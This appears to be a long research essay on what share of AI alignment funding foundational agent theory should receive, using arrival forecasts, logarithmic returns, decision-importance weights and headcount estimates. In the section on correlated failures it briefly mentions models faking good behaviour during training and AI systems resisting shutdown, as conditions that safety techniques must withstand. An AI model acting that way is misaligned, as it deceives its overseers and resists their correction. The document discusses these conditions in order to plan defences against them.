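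MacAskill and Taylor infer that someone should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 29% to 54% more in a 2027 scenario than in a 2035 one. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition and so should aim early. A funder with tens of billions of dollars, however, would find few good projects to support within a year or two. By 2035 the funder could have built organisations and trained people. If takeoff is slower by then, the funder might also be able to hire almost any number of AI researchers. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to think about dates closer to 2035.

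They acknowledge that their estimates are rough, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They initially expected later futures to be better, before they took the argument about China into account. Their two estimates are also not independent, since MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments he used. And a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is small compared with the crowding ratio, for which Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave answers from 1.4 to 30.

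This adjustment mostly counts against slow research in agent theory. Theory that is ready around 2035 would protect a future worth up to 1.5 times as much as the 2027 one, but theory that is ready in 2045 would protect a future worth only about 0.75 to 1 times as much.

The advice to experienced researchers does not fit theorists very well, because it assumes they can do something useful before 2028. A specialist in logical uncertainty who moved into evaluations would start as a beginner, and, as Manheim points out, the two kinds of work suit different people. The advice to funders fits better. If the shortage in agent theory is of people, money spent now could train theorists who are at their best around 2035, the date MacAskill and Taylor recommend to funders.

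### Greenblatt's case for early futures

Greenblatt gave several reasons why most people should focus on early arrival. Few people are preparing for it. Early futures are riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher, although he says this depends on his views about the risk. It is also easier to aim at a world much like today's, and people think better about something close and concrete. Finally, he expects work for early futures to carry over to late ones better than the reverse.

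He was talking about most people, or at least most of the available talent. Someone could accept everything he wrote and still want a few dozen people to work on agent theory.

#### Who will be working on the late problem

Late futures will plausibly be well staffed for alignment work in general. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, the charitable movement behind much of the early funding for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. Governments and companies would also have had longer to notice the problem.

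Agent theory has not grown like this, and a field that depends on a few senior people can disappear. In an invented example, 20 theorists working for 20 years do 400 researcher-years before a late deadline, and 1,000 near-term researchers working for six years do 6,000 before an early one. The crowding ratio is then 400/6,000, or 1/15, where Cotton-Barratt's colleagues used 10. With the weighted average for the dates and their 1.5 for foresight, the formula gives 1.3 × 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.13, so a dollar for theory in a late future is worth about seven and a half times a dollar for near-term work in an early one. This assumes the theory can work. If there is only a one in ten chance that it can, and near-term work certainly can, the ratio falls to about 0.75 and the two are nearly equal.

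This example counts only theorists, which is right if near-term methods cannot solve the late problem. If they can, the next twenty years of engineering work counts too, and the total is in the tens of thousands of researcher-years. The right total therefore depends on whether a funder thinks testing and monitoring could ever be enough, and that judgment can change the answer more than any plausible change in arrival dates.

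AI systems that do research might also make the field less neglected. If they contributed the equivalent of 6,000 researcher-years of theory shortly before a late deadline, the total would rise from 400 to 6,400, and the direct value of a dollar spent today would fall to a sixteenth of what it would otherwise be. The AI systems would mostly work on proofs, at least at first, so a funder who expects them to do a lot of research should pay for work on definitions, which could remain as neglected as it is now.

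#### Whether theorists have to guess

*Timelines to what?* argues that research for late futures is at a disadvantage because more people will eventually do it and because researchers have to speculate about circumstances that may be quite different from the present. Multiplier lists some of what people know about an early arrival of AI, such as which countries and companies would probably build it, which techniques they would use and which politicians would be in office.

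A policy researcher needs to know most of that, but a theorist working on when an agent can trust a smarter successor needs to know hardly any of it. The theorist's problem would be the same whether a Chinese government project or an American company built the AI, and whether the AI was a neural network or something that came later. The objection is therefore weaker for agent theory than for almost any other long-range work.

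Theorists still have to make guesses, as MIRI did with its proof-searching agents, and hope that the builders will listen. Forethought expects the United States and China to be about equally likely to lead if full automation comes in 2045, and expects people in AI safety to have much less access to the leading projects than they have now. Unlike personal influence, a published theorem can reach a laboratory where its author knows nobody, but someone there still has to think it matters.

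Dropping the objection completely would lower the foresight ratio in Cotton-Barratt's formula from 1.5 to 1, reducing the advantage of early work by a third. That reduction is useful, but crowding can make a much larger difference.

#### What carries over

Greenblatt's point about transfer is easier to bound. Suppose a dollar spent on near-term work does 1 unit of good if AI arrives by the end of 2036, and theory does none in that case. With a 43% chance of later arrival, and near-term work keeping a tenth of its value in the later future, theory must do more than about 1.4 units of good there to be the better use of the dollar. That bar rises to 1.8 if near-term work keeps half its value and 2.3 if it keeps all of it. So even if Greenblatt is entirely right about transfer, the bar for theory is only about 60% higher than in the one-tenth case.

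Whether theory does that much good in a late future is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the chance that the theory works. If that chance is one in ten, a bar of 1.8 means successful theory must be worth 18 times as much in a late future as near-term work is in an early one.

### When the important decisions happen

It may also be better to weight periods by "decision importance", as Multiplier suggests, than by the chance that AI arrives in them. Decision importance is the share of the most consequential decisions about AI that people make in each period. Some of these decisions have probably already happened, some will come shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction, and others will follow if people survive that. In a conversation, Greenblatt endorsed 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after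 2036. This distribution is noticeably later than his forecast for the technology itself.

The next step adjusts these shares for how much one person's work can achieve, multiplying them by 3 before 2029, by 1 for the two middle periods and by 1/3 after 2036. The results are 45, 25, 20 and about 13, which add up to 103. Dividing each by that total gives the second row of the table.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
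|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Adjusted with multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Adjusted with multipliers of 1.7, 1, 1 and 0.58 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 25% |

With plain arrival dates, the policy degree beats starting work at once, and weighting by decision importance widens its lead. After adjusting for how much influence work has in early and late futures, starting work at once is better.

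Multiplier says that the multipliers come from "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and that they are quite possibly totally wrong. The multipliers reflect the same two ideas as Greenblatt's reply, that early futures are more neglected and that it is clearer what would help in them.

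Together, those ideas imply that work before 2029 is nine times as valuable as work after 2036, but at least one of them looks doubtful for agent theory. If each accounts for a factor of three, the third row of the table (its figures are rounded) applies to a funder who accepts only one of them, and the first row applies to a funder who accepts neither.

The choice of row matters a lot for slow research. A project that does not start to help until the end of 2036 can influence only the futures in the last column. To match a project that helps equally in every period from now on, it would have to be about 2.5 times as good using the first row, 4 times using the third and almost 8 times using the second. The weighted average of the arrival forecasts gave 2.3, so the second row's leverage adjustment, taken at face value, more than triples how good the project must be. A funder who uses that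 row's 13% without checking whether the reasons for it apply to theory would be making the largest mistake in this part of the calculation.

The case for foundational agent theory gets a little stronger if we weight years by the importance of the decisions made in them instead of by the chance that transformative AI arrives then. Greenblatt's forecast, with a year added for the step to transformative AI, gives a 30% chance of arrival after 2036, but he places 40% of decision importance after that year. Some important decisions would come after transformative AI, perhaps including how far to let AI systems design their own successors, and an understanding of trust between agents could still be useful then.

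### Futures that look nearly hopeless

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects arguments for both sides. Several match Greenblatt's, but Delaney adds one that he calls firefighting. If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of that risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so the typical catastrophe might happen at a date before which AI had only a 20% chance of arriving. People who want to prevent catastrophes should then work on early futures.

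People who think the risk is very high can reach the opposite conclusion, by reasoning that Delaney calls "playing to your outs". In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand, and a player who is far behind should play as if one of them will come. Similarly, someone who thinks that early AI would almost certainly end in disaster might prepare for late AI, because they expect AI to have come late if people survive at all.

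The success curve makes both arguments precise. If the curve is logistic, the usual S-shape, and P is the chance that things go well, a little extra work raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is a half and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain either way.

Suppose an optimist gives people a 70% chance of success if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late. Multiplying the chance of success by the chance of failure gives 0.21 for the early future and 0.05 for the late one, so work does more than four times as much good in the early future. A pessimist might put the chances of success at 2% and 30%. The products are then 0.02 and 0.21, and work does about eleven times as much good in the late future. After weighting by the combined forecast of 57% early and 43% late, the optimist should favour early futures by about six to one and the pessimist should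 favour late ones by about eight to one. Both use the same forecast of when AI will arrive, so debating timelines would not settle their disagreement.

MIRI's leaders are the obvious example of pessimists. If they focused on the scenarios in which things could still go well, they would have reason to work for a pause, as they are doing. They would also have reason to support research that could make use of the pause, and a commenter made a similar objection when their theory team left. They can answer that preparing for such a scenario is worthwhile only if the work would help when it arrives, and they no longer expected much from the theory.

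The argument also depends heavily on how confident the pessimist is. If they allow a one in four chance that the early future's real chance of success is 50%, the average product for that future rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.08, and the preference for late futures shrinks from eight to one to about two to one. A little doubt has this effect because work matters most when the chance of success is near 50%.

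Delaney thinks the early side of the argument is slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's distribution, while granting that this is very simplistic. In the weighted average of the arrival forecasts, that percentile falls in mid-2030. Theorists would then have about three and a half years, which is enough time to write down open problems and failed definitions for AI researchers but not to complete a theory at the pace theorists have worked so far.

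He favors planning for early AI partly because there will be time to change plans if AI turns out to be slow, whereas someone who prepared for late AI can't make up the lost years if it comes early. He makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end. Agent theory fits this exception well, because newcomers need years of training from people who already know the field.

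Delaney also thinks that people should specialise even if they agree on timelines, with staff at AI companies planning for very early arrival and people still at school planning for a late one. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who would be an excellent theorist but a mediocre engineer has good reason to work on late futures even if they fully accept Greenblatt's forecast, and a funder who shares that forecast has good reason to pay for that work.

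## Calculating the share that agent theory should get

A funder choosing between two lines of work should move money to the one where the next dollar does more good, until the next dollar does equal good in both. Open Philanthropy, the large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, compares causes this way in its global health and wellbeing programme. Oehlsen (2024) describes the method in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* and treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. On this view, a field's small size is a reason to fund it only if it makes the next dollar do more good.

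### Deriving the rule

Suppose that spending x_i dollars on line of work i adds w_i × ln(x_i) to the chance that the transition to advanced AI goes well, where w_i measures how much the line matters and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of a line's funding then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is a reasonable guess for problems whose difficulty nobody knows.

One more dollar in line i adds w_i / x_i. At the best split this is the same for every line, so call the common value λ:

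w_i / x_i = λ, which gives x_i = w_i / λ.

The x_i add up to the whole budget B, so λ = (sum of all w) / B. Putting that back in gives

share of line i = x_i / B = w_i / (sum of all w).

The weight w_i is a sum over possible arrival dates. Each term is the line's usefulness in one period multiplied by the weight of that period.

The budget cancels out, so the best split is the same for $10 million as for $1 billion. But x_i has to include every funder's money, so a funder who controls a tenth of the field should give to whichever line the others have underfunded rather than copy the ideal split in its own grants.

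*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) finds support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. These are large fields with many separate problems, whereas agent theory is small and not clearly made up of separate problems.

### A worked example

A commenter on Delaney's post suggested a grid with kinds of work as rows, arrival periods as columns, and a rough rating of high, medium or low in each cell. The grid below uses numbers instead. The usefulness figures are invented for illustration, and only their ratios matter, since multiplying them all by the same amount doesn't change the shares.

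| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of agent theory | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Usefulness of near-term work | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Period weight by decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Period weight after adjusting for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The value of theory starts near zero because almost none of it would be ready before 2029, then rises at about the rate implied by the earlier guesses about payoff lag. Near-term work loses value later, as its findings age and its methods are applied to systems they weren't designed for. The figures for theory are optimistic, since they assume a 50% chance that it works at all.

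With the decision-importance weights, the calculation is:

- theory: 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.328
- near-term work: 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.76
- share for theory: 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.76) = 30%

Out of $100 million, theory gets about $30 million. If it got only $5 million, the next dollar for theory would add 0.328/5 = 0.066, compared with 0.76/95 = 0.008 for near-term work, so it would do about eight times as much good. The gap shrinks as money moves from near-term work to theory, and closes when theory has about $30 million.

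Adjusting for leverage puts much more weight on the years before 2029, when theory contributes almost nothing. The two sums become 0.168 and 0.897, and theory's share falls to 16%.

### Doubt about dates and doubt about the theory

An outsider might give the theory a 10% chance of working instead of 50%. If a problem has a probability p of being solvable, the value of working on it is exactly p times what it would be if everyone knew it was solvable, according to the author's reply to a reader of the Global Priorities Project post. The outsider's estimate would therefore cut the theory's weight to a fifth of what it was.

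| Share for agent theory | Even chance that it can work | One in ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-importance weights | 30% | 8% |
| Leverage-adjusted weights | 16% | 4% |

Changing the period weights roughly halves the share. Changing the chance that theory works divides it by about four.

The choice of arrival forecast can change theory's share more than the choice between these two sets of weights. Theory's share is 13% if the probabilities for the four periods come from Lifland and colleagues' forecast, allowing for a slowdown, and 45% if they come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Those are the earliest and latest of the five forecasts, and the gap between the two shares is about as large as the effect of a fivefold change in tractability. But few funders would rely entirely on either forecast, and the weighted average of the five gives 30%, the same as decision importance.

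Views on whether the theory can work vary more widely, and averaging does less to settle them. For an outsider, any chance from 5% to 30% looked defensible. That range alone moves the share from 4% to 21% with one set of weights and from 2% to 10% with the other. MIRI's leaders would put the chance below 5%, and some theorists would put it above 30%. A funder with a day to improve the estimate should spend it on the theory's record and prospects rather than on the forecasts.

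Someone who can't decide between a 50% chance and a 10% chance should average the two before working out the share. If both are equally plausible, the average is 30%, which gives theory 21% or 10%.

The estimate should also change as results arrive or fail to arrive. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that the theory can work, and that a workable theory would have a 60% chance of producing a clear advance within ten years. If ten years pass without one, the chance that the theory can work falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, and its share under the decision-importance weights falls from 30% to 20%. However, failure might mean that an approach is bad, or that it is good but the problem is hard. Wu models this uncertainty in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, and finds that the best search goes back and forth between new approaches and old ones. Ten years without a clear advance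 are therefore a reason to try other kinds of theory as well as to spend less on theory.

### How quickly returns fall

More generally, the next dollar in a line is worth w_i / x_i^η, where η (eta) sets how fast returns fall. The logarithmic rule is the case where η = 1. When η is lower, a line can absorb more money before it becomes much less productive. Setting the marginal values equal gives each line money in proportion to w_i^(1/η), so an η below 1 exaggerates differences between the weights.

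*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grants as logarithmic (η = 1) by default, but in 2021 modelled GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities, with η = 0.375. The next table applies the 2021 value to the example and adds a case in which returns diminish faster than logarithmically.

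| η | Decision importance, even chance | Leverage-adjusted, even chance | Decision importance, one in ten | Leverage-adjusted, one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 23% | 16% |

This matters at least as much as tractability, but people argue about it far less. GiveWell's figure probably doesn't carry over to alignment, because a charity that hands out malaria nets can do nearly the same thing again in the next district. Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the post, still favoured the logarithm for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. But he thought something closer to the post's model might fit research funding, since there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially once a funder advertises that it will pay. Agent theory could easily attract such research if its budget grew tenfold in two years.

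### Thresholds and small teams

All the curves in that table fall from the first dollar. *Concave and convex altruism*, another Forum post, describes projects whose returns rise at first, perhaps because of start-up costs or because a larger group lets people specialise, and fall only later. When returns are S-shaped like this, comparing the return on the next dollar in each line can give the wrong answer.

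In an invented example, ten theorists have a 0.2% chance of finishing in time, twenty have 0.8%, forty have 6% and eighty have 10%. Each person who does near-term work instead adds 0.12 percentage points to the chance of success.

- Going from ten theorists to twenty gains 0.6 points and gives up 1.2, so a cautious funder would refuse.
- Going from ten to forty gains 5.8 points and gives up 3.6, so a bolder funder would agree.
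- Going on to eighty gains another 4 points and gives up 4.8, which is too many.

The right answer is forty people, and a funder who tested the idea with ten extra people would never find it. Small errors also matter more when there is a threshold. With diminishing returns, a slightly lower opinion of the theory means a slightly smaller budget, but with a threshold it can cut the budget from forty people to ten, or to none.

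Carl Shulman, commenting on that post, doubted that effective altruism's returns as a whole have this shape, partly because donors don't know where a project's threshold lies. If the threshold could be at twenty people or at two thousand, each extra person has a small chance of being the one who gets the project over it, and averaging the possible curves gives diminishing returns again. The logarithmic rule comes from the same reasoning, so a funder should give it up only if there is a specific reason to think the early dollars do little.

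There may be a reason to doubt that work on agent theory has diminishing returns. The Global Priorities Project describes a task with an unpredictable part and a predictable part, where the predictable part requires 1,000 units. Any total below 1,000 is then worthless, however well the unpredictable part goes. If turning a finished theory into a method that companies can use takes several hundred person-years of ordinary engineering, someone has to expect to fund that too, or the theorists' work may go nowhere. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises the general habit of assuming diminishing returns, with efforts to change large institutions in mind. Getting AI companies to replace the methods they know would be such an effort.

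Team size is easier to study than thresholds in theory-building. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) compared the size of British university research groups with their scores in the 2008 national assessment. In their model, a group's strength comes partly from its members and partly from the links between them. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible links, so strength grows faster than headcount until the group is too big for everyone to talk to everyone else. They define critical mass as half the size at which this growth slows. A new recruit adds less to a group below critical mass than to a large group.

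| Field | Critical mass (people) |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | about 6 |
| Philosophy and theology | about 9 or 10 |
| Physics | about 13 |
| Computer science | about 6, 16 or 25, depending on the fit |

Agent theory lies somewhere between the first three fields, so a team of perhaps six to ten people should be enough, and a lone mathematician with good correspondents may do well. The evidence is a correlation between group size and research quality, which could arise because good groups attract people. Kenna and Berche argue that this cannot be the main cause, because quality stops rising with size well before it reaches the maximum score. A group can also score well on their measure by producing respected publications, which agent theorists could do without making anyone safer.

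A minimum team size matters little for the field as a whole. If alignment research employs 1,000 people, even a 4% share is forty people, enough for several groups. The minimum matters for a funder with money for only three people. That funder would do better to add them to an existing group than to start a new one. If no group exists, the choice is between funding at least six people and funding none.

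### Counting neglectedness twice

The logarithmic rule already favors neglected work, since it divides w_i by the money a line receives. The leverage multipliers that Multiplier applied to the period weights also account for neglect. They lower the weights for years after 2036, partly because many more people will have worked on AI safety by then.

Most of those extra people will do near-term work. If a funder discounts the late period for crowding by near-term researchers and uses the result to set theory's budget, theory gets less money because another field is crowded. The milder period weights from the previous section can serve as the multipliers without neglectedness. With them, theory's share is 23% if it has a 50% chance of working, and between 5% and 6% if it has a 10% chance. Both figures are about 1.4 times what they were with the full adjustment.

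The opposite mistake is to treat neglect as reason enough to fund work, whatever its quality. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that money does more good in a neglected area. Under the formula, if theory receives a tenth as much money as near-term work but has a twentieth of its weight, the next dollar does half as much good in theory as in near-term work.

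### Lines that do the same job, and lines that fail together

In the worked example, theory and near-term work each have their own logarithm, as though they were solving separate problems. The same split comes out if both are necessary and the chance of success is a product of the two, x_T^(w_T) × x_N^(w_N), because the logarithm of that product is the same sum. But if theory and near-term work are two ways of doing one job, the logarithm should apply to the total useful work in each period:

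chance of success = sum over periods of (period weight) × ln(u_N × x_N + u_T × x_T),

where u_N and u_T are the usefulness figures from the grid.

This change removes theory from the budget completely. Starting with all the money in near-term work, moving the first dollar to theory helps only if the ratio u_T/u_N, averaged over the periods with their weights, is greater than 1. With the decision-importance weights the average is

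0.15 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.375 + 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.58.

Theory would need a usefulness of more than about 1.1 after 2036, over twice that of near-term work, to deserve any funding. So the 30% depends on the belief that theory can do something in late futures that more testing and monitoring could not. A funder who thinks enough near-term work could do the same should ignore the 30%, even if they accept every number in the grid.

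Two lines of research can also do different jobs and still fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, so the last nine add no protection.

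Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on the supervision of a weaker model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
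- Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave generally.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- What the model learns in alignment training carries over badly to new situations.

They conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. They call their analysis exploratory, and they did not rate agent theory. The two techniques with the fewest vulnerabilities in their table have a high "safety tax": they are so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that companies may not use them. Agent theory could well have the same weakness.

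How much this changes the share depends on which futures theory works in. Suppose near-term methods succeed in 60% of late futures and theory succeeds in 10%. If the two are independent, theory rescues 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of late futures. If theory works only where near-term methods fail, it rescues the full 10%, and if it works only where they succeed, it rescues none. The usefulness of theory after 2036 could therefore be anywhere from zero to two and a half times the estimate that assumes independence. Theory that assumes as little as possible about how an AI system is built is the most likely to be near the top of that range. Theory that people will use only in a slow takeoff is near the bottom, because near-term methods do best in slow takeoffs.

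Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. Their example is Thornley's proposal to design agents that do not resist being shut down. Companies may not need such agents today, but if AI systems begin to resist shutdown, they would want another training method to switch to. A reserve method has to exist before it is needed, which is a reason to fund some theory even while cheaper methods are working.

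#### When the outcome is already settled

Correlation can affect whole futures as well as techniques. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of someone lobbying for a bill that has even odds of passing a city council. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying might change the result. If they will all follow the mayor, whose mind is made up but unknown, the odds are still even, but lobbying is much less likely to change the result.

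The logistic success curve shows how much less. When P, the chance that things go well, is itself uncertain, with an average of m, the expected effect of a little extra work is in proportion to m × (1 − m) minus the variance of P. An undecided council has m = 0.5 and no variance, which gives 0.25. If P is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is about 0.2, and the result is only 0.05, a fifth as much. (The pessimist in the previous section gained from doubt because that doubt also raised the average.)

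The chance that the outcome is already settled, whatever research is done, doesn't change the shares if it is the same in every period. If late futures are more likely to be settled than early ones, theory's share falls. This may be the case, perhaps because by 2040 either simple methods will already have solved the problem or nobody in charge will listen to theorists. Cutting the weight of the period after 2036 to a fifth of its original value lowers theory's share from 30% to about 18%.

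### Why a funder with one goal still spreads its money

Investors spread their money to avoid large losses, but a funder who wants the best chance of a good outcome gains nothing from making that chance the same for every timeline. Suppose one plan has a 40% chance of success whether AI comes early or late, and another has a 70% chance if it comes early and 20% if it comes late. If both dates are equally likely, the second plan has a 45% chance overall, so the funder should choose it.

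Tomasik concludes that an altruist should give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, unless two charities tie, because the spread of outcomes is irrelevant and diversifying can only lower the average. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* makes the related point that one altruist has little need to balance an investment portfolio, since other altruists are already doing the balancing.

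That conclusion holds for amounts too small to change a charity's returns. If returns never fell, the whole field would follow Tomasik's advice, and theory would get nothing because its weight in the example is 0.328 against 0.76. Theory gets its 30% share only because returns diminish.

Near-term work does most of its good before 2037, and theory does most of its good afterwards. Because their benefits fall in different futures, the two lines of work don't use up the same opportunities. If they did the same job and their benefits came at the same time, a funder would support only the better one.

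Spreading money among projects that attack the same problem can also be worthwhile, even for a society that does not mind risk, because it uses only the best result (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987, *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*). If two projects each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% if they are independent, 30% if they succeed and fail together, and 60% if the success of one rules out the other. Dasgupta and Maskin mention that this last case can arise in basic research, when only one approach is right and nobody knows which. A single project is better if increasing returns outweigh the benefit of parallel projects.

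This is a reason not to give agent theory's entire share to one school. Logical induction, natural latents and the study of trust between agents rest on different assumptions, so funding all three is more likely to produce an approach that works than spending the same money on one, provided each group is large enough to function. Funders may have to insist on this variety, because Dasgupta and Maskin show that competition leads researchers to choose projects that are too similar. A researcher gains from beating a rival to a result, even though society gains nothing from having it discovered twice.

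### The field's share and one person's choice

The 16% share applies to the whole field. Individual researchers can't divide their careers in that proportion, so each has to choose either agent theory or the other kind of work.

When the field is already at the right split between theory and near-term work, the next unit of work does equal good in either, so a person should do whichever they are relatively better at. Otherwise, they should also consider how far the field is from that split. Suppose the right share for theory is 16% and it has 8%. The next unit of theory is then worth about 2.2 times the next unit of near-term work, so someone half as productive at theory as at near-term work should still, narrowly, choose theory. If theory has 32%, a newcomer should choose it only if they would be at least 2.5 times as productive at it as at near-term work.

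Differences in skill can easily be that large, since people suited to the mathematics are often not suited to machine learning. A researcher therefore needs only a rough estimate of the right share, but a fairly good idea of their own skills.

A small donor is in a similar position, except that talent doesn't affect where their money should go. They should give everything to theory if it has less than its share and nothing if it has more. Donors who all reason this way at the same time could overshoot, but if returns diminish, later donors can see the field filling up and correct the mistake. The problem is worse when projects need a minimum amount of funding to make progress. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten donors and ten projects, where each project needs all ten donors to get anywhere. Unless the donors choose the same project, they achieve very little.

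Small donors also have to judge proposals, and learning enough about agent theory to tell a good one from a bad one could take weeks, which makes no sense for a gift of $2,000. Shulman mentions donor lotteries as one answer. Donors pool their money, one of them wins the right to direct all of it, and only the winner has to do the research.

### False precision and what the exercise is good for

The figures of 30%, 16%, 8% and 4% come from eight invented usefulness numbers and two sets of weights, one built from survey answers to a different question. With the leverage-adjusted weights and a one in ten chance of working, changing η alone moved the share from 0.02% to 16%. Treating the two lines as substitutes moved it to zero. The estimate that theory should get 15.8% of alignment funding therefore depends on the assumptions chosen, and other choices could give a very different share.

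Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) works through examples such as a trial of statins for tuberculosis and better conditions for broiler chickens. People can later count the patients or birds to see how far off those estimates were, but nobody will ever be able to do this for an estimate of how useful theory is after 2036. Cotton-Barratt, whose models are simpler than this one, hesitated to take their output at face value and saw more value in using them to find which estimates to improve.

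Choosing the wrong share does fairly little harm, however, if returns are close to logarithmic. If the right share is 16%, giving theory 8% is like losing about 3% of the whole alignment budget, and giving it 32% is like losing about 7%. Giving 16% when the right share is 4% is also like losing about 7%. But giving 1% when the right share is 16% is like losing a quarter of the budget, because the first few dollars count for so much under logarithmic returns. That last figure is less reliable than the others. A logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so under this rule spending nothing is never optimal, whatever the facts.

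The calculation is more useful in reverse, because a funder usually has a share in mind already and can work out what chance of success the theory would need to justify it. The table gives this chance, using the same usefulness figures and logarithmic returns.

| Share for agent theory | Chance it must have of working, by decision importance | With leverage-adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% |
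| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 13% | 30% |
| 20% | 29% | 67% |

A funder who accepts the leverage adjustment and wants to give theory 20% must believe that theory will probably work, which hardly anyone outside the field does. A funder who gives 1% must believe either that theory's chances are at most about one in thirty or that near-term work could do the same job. Either belief is possible, but people can use evidence to argue about these beliefs, which is hard to do with a bare percentage.

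## Comparing the share with what agent theory receives now

About twenty people worked on agent theory at the end of 2026, roughly 2% of those doing technical AI safety research. They probably received less than 1% of the money. Both figures change several-fold with the definition of agent theory.

### Counting the theorists

The narrowest definition includes only organisations that exist to do agent theory. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the staff of about 70 technical safety organisations and puts four of them under agent foundations. One is MIRI, whose ten-person effort closed in 2024. The others are Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Those three employ eight of the roughly 600 people on the list, or 1.3%. The listed organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to about 390 people, of whom 17, or 4.4%, were theorists.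 That comparison is rough, because the list uses each organisation's recent size for every earlier year.

Many theorists work alone or in pairs and belong to none of these organisations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists people by line of research instead. It lists eight under agent foundations, including Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, and four more under natural abstractions, including Wentworth and Lorell. Another three are under Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, whose goal is a mathematical theory covering both human and artificial agents. Another five are under corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept human correction.

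That makes twenty different people. This is the fairest count because it covers the problems agent theorists set themselves and leaves out theory about how neural networks learn. But it is rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and gives most of these lines a headcount of "1-10". The true number could be anywhere from 15 to 50. As a rough check, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) gives a planned attendance of about 35 for the field's five-day conference in March.

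A broad definition of agent theory also includes neighbouring theory, such as proofs that a safety method would work given unlimited resources, and game theory for groups of AI systems. By Arb Research's headcounts, this work adds between 17 and 40 people, for a total of about 50.

The number of technical safety staff is uncertain too. The 2025 analysis found 21% annual growth, so 600 people would become about 730 a year later. But one reader noticed that each revision of the list had raised the counts for past years, and inferred that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. The table uses 730 and double that, 1,460.

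| What counts as agent theory | People | Share of technical safety staff | Yearly cost at $200,000 each | Share of 2026 technical safety money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations devoted to it | 8 | 0.5–1.1% | $1.6 million | 0.2% |
| People named in the core lines | 20 | 1.4–2.7% | $4 million | 0.4% |
| Core lines and neighbouring theory | about 50 | 3.4–6.8% | $10 million | 1% |

The cost per person is an assumption. The last column is based on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose list of funders adds up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Both totals include policy work and some double-counted money. About 55% of the field's staff do technical work, so the table assigns technical research 55% of the 2026 total, or about $1 billion.

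If theorists cost $4 million in both years, their share of the money fell from 1.3% to 0.4% because everything else grew. These figures overstate the fall, since some of the largest 2026 grants cover several years. The list omits AI companies' own safety budgets, and including them would lower theory's share further.

### Where the money comes from

For most of its history the field had one large employer, MIRI, which spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2023. Not all of that was for agent theory, because MIRI was also running its engineering-heavy programme. Even so, MIRI's budget was bigger than what all the core theorists together seem to have now.

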